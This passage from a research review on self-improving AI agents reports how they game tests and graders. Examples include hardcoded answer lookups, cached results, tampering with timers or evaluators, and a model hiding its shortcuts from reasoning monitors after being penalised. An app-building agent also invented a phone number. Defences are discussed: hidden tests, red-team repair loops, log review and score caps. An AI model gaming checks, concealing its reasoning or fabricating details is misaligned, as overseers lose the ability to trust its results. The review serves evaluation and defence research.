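Studies from 2026 report higher figures, partly because they define hacking more broadly. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts an optimisation as hacking if it improves the score the agent sees but not results on held-out tasks. This was true of 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The count can include code that merely fits the visible tasks too closely, so it doesn't measure deliberate cheating.

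*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check only sorting or grouping, while a hidden test might use several operations in one query. The specification required everything the hidden tests checked.

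Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under all three search methods. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, so some of the failures probably reflect limited ability.

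To measure how many tasks could be gamed, Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks. They found that 323 of the tasks, or 16%, had tests that a model could pass without doing the work.

Hacking can be much rarer in a system built to resist it. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a self-improving system that writes kernels and checks each new record for robustness. Of the records checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that hacking declined along one line of agents, although the selection process never measured hacking.

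### Checking correctness before speed

The most direct defence is to give no credit for speed until the result passes a correctness test, as in Dong and colleagues' formula. In *CompoundingKernel*, a kernel that fails on even one of the benchmark's workloads cannot enter the archive.

The test has to be hard for the agent to anticipate. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that some agents computed an answer during the correctness check, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. Others returned an object that did no calculation until the evaluator compared it with the right answer. The benchmark therefore repeats the correctness test with random inputs and clears the chip's cache before each timed run. It also compares each kernel's speed with the hardware's physical limit, since a kernel that appears to beat the limit indicates an error.

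These checks take computing time, and the gate itself can be faulty. For a while, the scorer in *CompoundingKernel* accepted evaluations that had run too few workloads. Formal proof would be a stronger check, but *CompoundingKernel* found no tool that could fully model the operations of the newest Nvidia chips, and the best candidate covered about 16% of the problems. A strict gate also gives no partial credit to a promising program that fails on one unusual input.

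### Hiding the score that counts

Designers can give the agent one set of tests to work with and use another to choose which version to keep, so that an agent gains no advantage in selection by memorising the visible answers. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for made-up tool calls, and saw hacking more often when the functions were left visible. In Zhong and colleagues' work, agents that could read the evaluator's code found the slowed-reference trick twice, while agents without the code did not find it in 49 attempts.

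Hidden tests give the agent less help in finding its mistakes and take more work to write. Like any held-out set, they also become less reliable when a loop repeatedly uses their results to select candidates.

An agent with access to the evaluator's computer may be able to tamper with the tests without seeing them. NIST, the US standards agency, says this risk is greatest for agents that can run code or use the internet. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference answers out of the candidate's reach and scans each program for attempts to alter the timer or evaluator. It also tells the agent not to cheat but does not count that instruction as enforcement, which is sensible given METR's results with o3. Scans can miss unfamiliar tricks, and strict rules may exclude useful code.

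### Attacking the grader first

Designers can also look for flaws before the agent does. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three agents:

1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the test to block the trick.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change.

The loop repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. The Red Queen Gödel Machine applies the same idea by training reviewers to reject work that fooled their predecessors.

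| Successful attacks by a stronger model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known tricks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, known tricks | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The hacker and fixer used Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacks in the table. KernelBench was easier to protect because its tasks share one evaluator, so a repair for one task protects them all. Terminal-Bench has many different tests, and most of the known tricks still worked there.

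Repairs can also block legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. That solution never used one legitimate method of loading code, so the fixer blocked that method without anyone noticing. Repairs that stop today's attackers may also fail against a more capable agent.

### Reading the logs

Logs can reveal hacking that isn't apparent from the score. METR examined o3's unusually high scores on RE-Bench by hand, but it could not use high scores to pick out suspicious runs on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and a cheat can score the same as a perfect solution. A scale with no upper limit therefore makes the crudest hacks more damaging but easier to notice.

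On HCAST, METR had another model read the logs and flag suspicious runs for people to check. METR compared this method with flagging runs that had high scores, using the same set of runs by an older model. Both methods found the same two cases of hacking, the log reader found two more, and the high scores revealed one other. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so people still had to review the results.

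METR warned in 2025 that penalising models whenever a log reveals cheating could teach them to cheat in ways that the log reader can't detect. It pointed to OpenAI's finding that training models not to exploit a task sometimes leads them to cheat more cleverly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described an accidental example in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

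METR suggests using the logs to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring function, without punishing the model. This keeps the logs useful, but each new trick requires another repair. Asking agents to criticise their own work takes less effort but is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism cut hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some set-ups, but it didn't consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made hacking more common.

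### Capping the reward without restoring the ceiling

Capping a score limits how much any hack can gain, including hacks that nobody has discovered. It also limits real progress. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that gains on a capped score must eventually shrink towards zero. Capping a score to prevent hacking therefore restores the limit that an open-ended objective was supposed to remove.

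One way to limit gaming is to cap the score for each task but leave the set of tasks open. If each task is worth at most 3 points, as in Dong and colleagues' clipped log-ratio, ten tasks can add up to 30 points and a thousand to 3,000. The total has no fixed maximum as long as new tasks keep arriving, but a flaw in one task can add at most 3 points.

The cap has to apply to each task, not to the average. In the example with the faulty timer, capping the average speedup at 5 would still give the cheating agent 5 and the honest agent 3. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that, in training, squashing only the average reward still lets rare, huge errors drive it up.

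Capping each task does not remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per task and 16% of tasks are hackable, as in Zhong and colleagues' audit. An agent that gets the full 3 points on every hackable task and works honestly on the rest averages

0.16 × 3 + 0.84 × 1 = 1.32

It would beat an equally capable honest agent by 32%. A flaw in shared timing code would be worse, because it could bring every task to its cap. A system that writes its own tasks could also fill the set with ones it knows how to cheat on, so something outside the system has to decide which tasks count.

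Where a physical limit is known, designers can set the cap there. No kernel can run faster than the chip allows, so this cap excludes only impossible results. However, it still allows large false gains if current kernels are far from the limit, and the estimate of the limit may be wrong. Most tasks have no known limit, and designers have to raise a low cap from time to time so that it doesn't stop progress.

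### The objection to unlimited optimisation

Some researchers think better scoring cannot solve the underlying problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing any fixed goal defined by outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In their model, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the danger doesn't come from unbounded rewards.

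In one hypothetical example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent relaxes the safety thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which makes a serious blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would probably do little harm, because it would lack the skill to get its changes accepted.

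The formal argument concerns how much the designer must tell the system. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is safe or unsafe, and the system can bring about only some of them. To keep the chance of a safe result at v or higher, the designer has to supply at least

bits ≥ (1 / a) × D(v ‖ s)

where s is the share of outcomes that are safe, a is the chance that any given outcome is attainable, and D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities v and s. A small a matters because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to rank a huge number of alternatives correctly.

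Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about four million bits, or half a megabyte. If the chance is one in a trillion, the designer needs about 500 gigabytes. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the chance that an outcome is attainable, which nobody has measured.

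It also depends on how well the system can generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes the system knows its environment and finds the best plan for its objective.

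Under the same model, Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising with even a little information about the true reward can improve on the starting point if the system's capability stays low enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. It is a reason to stop optimising early or keep a system close to a known safe one, but doing so also limits what the system can achieve. They suggest that systems might instead keep learning what people want while they operate, so that the objective is no longer fixed.

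Zhang and colleagues, who favour open-ended systems, see reward hacking by the agent that removed its markers as support for the view that optimising a fixed measure often leads to pathological results. They see this as a reason to explore many kinds of solution, including some with lower scores. They ran their experiments in isolated environments under human supervision, and accept that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

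Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, so the task is to make open-ended systems safe. They want people to understand and guide these systems' discoveries. Their definition requires that an observer can still learn from the system, so they argue that keeping it understandable makes it both safer and more useful. But defining open-endedness this way doesn't prevent a system from going beyond what people can follow.

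Open-ended systems are also hard to guide, even while people still understand their results, because they often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design. Without direction, a system exploring all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an open-ended system should alert people to surprising and possibly important discoveries, but they regard steering it without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

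## Testing whether the measured improvement is real

Even when nobody games the score, a self-improvement loop can report progress that disappears on the next test. "The system has improved" can also mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The score on the selection tasks rose | Run the old and new versions on those tasks several times |
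| The gain carries over to hidden data | Use the same kinds of task with data that played no part in the search |
| The gain carries over to new kinds of task | Use tasks from fields that the search never touched |
| The new version is better at making the next improvement | Let the old and new versions each drive a loop, with the same starting point and budget |

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others.

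### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Suppose a loop produces 100 agents, and each would solve exactly 50% of tasks in the long run. One test run has a measurement error (standard deviation) of 2 percentage points, because the model makes random choices and some tasks happen to suit one agent better than another. The loop keeps the agent with the highest score. The highest of 100 such scores lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so

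expected best score = 50 + 2.5 × 2 = 55%

The measured gain is five points, although no agent is better than any other. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Testing the top-scoring agent on new tasks corrects it, because the agent's luck on the first test doesn't carry over. Its expected score on those tasks is 50%.

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the real part of the winner's lead is on average

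real share = 1² / (1² + error²)

With an error of 2 points, only a fifth of the lead is real. Averaging several independent runs per candidate reduces the error and also helps the loop pick a better agent.

| Runs per candidate | Measurement error | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |

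Testing each of the 100 candidates 16 times would double the true gain but take 1,600 runs instead of 100. Testing every candidate once and rerunning only the best few takes fewer runs. However, repeating the same tasks doesn't help if they happen to favour one agent, so the final check needs new tasks.

Noise can also make a loop reject real improvements. If the loop records the lucky 55% as the score to beat, an agent that truly solves 52% has only a 7% chance of beating that score in a single run. Designers can avoid this by retesting the current best agent alongside each challenger.

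### How AIDE² separates visible and private scores

In September 2026, the company Weco AI described AIDE² in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. AIDE² is one of the few systems whose designers have looked for evidence on all four claims. In its inner loop, a research agent repeatedly rewrites a program to raise the program's score on a task. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

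1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then edits the best one.
2. The new version works on tasks from three fields: machine learning, hard optimization puzzles and the design of scaffolds. It sees a public score for each program it writes.
3. When it has spent a fixed amount of money on a task, it submits one program.
4. The system scores the submitted programs on private data. The version's grade is its average private score over all tasks and several runs of each.
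5. If the grade is the highest so far, the next round edits this version.

The budget covered both the model's tokens and the cost of running programs, so a version couldn't win by spending more. The language models also stayed the same, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

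The private scores changed many decisions. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best version on the public scores. A loop that relied on public scores might have accepted them.

Some of the accepted steps may be partly due to luck. The researchers consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted steps added an average of only 0.011 each. The total rise of 0.075 is much harder to explain by chance, but the final grade is the highest of about a hundred, so it is probably somewhat too high. The researchers warn that a single false acceptance can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later edit builds on it.

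### Whether the gains carried over

The researchers then tested the agents on four benchmarks they had not used in the search. They compared the starting agent, the version accepted at step 47, the final version from step 85 and the engineers' agent. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
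| MLE-bench: average percentile | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-Bench: improvement on research code | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecast skill | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

The final version beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the engineers' agent was clear on ALE-Bench but negligible on FML-Bench. Gains from the later part of the search also transferred less well. Between steps 47 and 85, the selection grade kept rising, but only one external benchmark, ALE-Bench, clearly improved.

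ALE-Bench, MLE-bench and FML-Bench contain new tasks from fields the search had covered. WeatherBench 2 comes from a new field, and the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Both evolved versions found nearly the same large improvement in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the engineers' agent each found a comparable improvement at most once. This is good evidence of transfer, but it comes from a single task.

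The changes to the agent's code make the gains easier to believe. The starting agent always built on its best program so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and reads a short summary of earlier work. By the end of a run on ALE-Bench, its prompts were about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

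At least one change in the final version had no effect on which programs were chosen. This rule, meant to avoid choosing programs with lucky scores, penalises each candidate according to its distance from the median of the top scores, but the penalty never changed the order of the candidates.

The final scaffold also worked with other models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

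Reward hacking fell too, although the grade didn't measure it. The researchers asked the agents to write fast kernels, timed each one in isolation and then inserted it into a program that trains a model. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, during training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

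Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the number of hacks fell from 21 to 12, and the final version produced only three fewer than the engineers' agent. The definition of a hack also includes kernels that fail to work elsewhere for reasons unrelated to cheating. In one case, though, the system clearly passed up an opportunity to cheat. A private scoring program crashed on every test case whenever one failed, and the final version contains a patch that fixes this fault instead of exploiting it.

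### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

The eight-day run can't show that the evolved agents are better at improving agents, because the engineers' agent drove the outer loop throughout. To test this, the researchers started six new runs of 50 steps in what they call an ignition test. The version from step 47 drove three of the runs, and the engineers' agent drove the other three. All six began by editing the version from step 47.

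The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

A conclusive test could take a lot of computing time. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true difference between the two drivers is 0.005, an experiment would need about 63 runs per driver for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run would take about four days at the pace of the original.

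Even if the evolved agent had clearly beaten the engineers' agent, this would not have shown that self-improvement made it a better improver, because the starting agent might already have been better suited to the job. To find out, the researchers would also have to do some runs with the starting agent making the improvements.

### RSI Bench

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well current agents can do the research that recursive self-improvement would require. Scale Labs published the benchmark on December 2. It contains 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to running models more efficiently. About 60 AI researchers contributed.

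An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. It can run a validation script any number of times to check its progress. The benchmark then scores its submission on a hidden test by the share of the gap it closes between the baseline score and the best theoretically possible score.

Each task has to pass eight checks before it enters the benchmark:

1. Reviewers check that the proposal leaves room for improvement and has a realistic budget.
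2. Software checks the format, and a model reviews the task against 43 criteria.
3. A submission that changes nothing must come back as invalid.
4. The organisers rerun the baseline to measure how much its hidden score varies.
5. Agents try to cheat the grader, and the organisers fix any trick that works.
6. Four leading agents attempt the task three times each.
7. A model reads the logs of those attempts for rule-breaking.
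8. Two researchers check that the task is clear, hard for leading models and able to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. However, scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

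The scores are low partly because the benchmark's organisers admit only tasks that leading models find hard. The scale may also exaggerate the weakness in pre-training if the pre-training tasks count zero loss as the best possible result, since no model can reach zero loss on ordinary text.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. They treat skill at these tasks as necessary for it, but don't claim that skill is sufficient. Nothing an agent builds during the benchmark goes back into the agent, so even a score of 100% would show only that the agent is a good researcher. Testing for recursion would require building the agent's discoveries into a successor and measuring whether the successor makes faster progress on the same budget.

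An agent also may not need to be good at every one of these tasks. One that chooses poor pre-training experiments could still speed up research by writing code for people who choose good ones. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Under LessWrong's definition, a system must improve its own ability to improve itself. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for strong feedback.

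### Measuring a whole organisation

METR studied this feedback at Anthropic, where both people and AI build the models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

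The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but the figure depends on how METR analysed the data:

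| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reports that the estimate changes with the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later growth look faster than it was.

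Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Including the newer, unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The comparison is over time and has no control group, because nobody can observe the same company without its AI.

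Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Computing power for experiments is separate from the power used in the final training run, and a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses the model

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI does the extra labour, the rest of the increase depends on the extra computing power. One could still credit AI with some of the remaining increase if the company bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive.

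A doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument can be followed with round numbers:

1. Suppose better methods and more training compute had each contributed half of past progress, one unit a year each. If the contribution from compute stays at one, methods must contribute three units to double the total.
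2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of experiment compute doesn't accelerate, tripling progress in methods takes nine times the labour, because √9 = 3.
3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each new one takes more work, so the figure has to rise further.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. This seems to match, but Brinsa reports that METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Tadepalli's argument also challenges step 2, because more computing power for experiments would reduce the extra labour needed.

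### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Some of the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration are also missing.

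*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. The redaction limits what readers can conclude about future acceleration.

METR's access still allowed it to correct the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the same report that the factor might exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe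 was low.

Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, but it controlled what METR could see and publish. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Readers can therefore follow the outline of METR's reasoning, but they can't repeat the analysis.

### Open-world evaluations

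METR's estimate, like RSI Bench, mostly concerns tasks that software can grade. For many goals, such as running a business well, no automatic score captures what people want. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a few long, realistic projects and having people study in detail what it does. These evaluations often involve real customers or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they record doing so.

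A high benchmark score may overstate what an agent can do elsewhere, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Scores can also be too low, for example when an agent that could otherwise finish a project gets stuck on a login test designed to keep out bots.

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some login details were stored. The project cost about $1,000. Building the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

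The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a complete success. In a self-improvement loop, reading the logs could reveal that later versions finish more projects by taking shortcuts that the score doesn't penalise.

Such evaluations are poorly suited to choosing among a hundred rewrites. Another project that Kapoor and colleagues discuss, in which agents built a compiler, cost about $20,000. With only a few runs, variation between attempts can also be larger than the difference between agents. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. An agent that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

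Open-ended projects work better as an occasional check on versions of an agent that a cheaper test has already selected. Designers could give the first and latest agents the same project several times and ask experts to judge the results without telling them which agent produced which. Both agents would need to start at about the same time, because the internet changes and an agent tested a year later might find the solution online.
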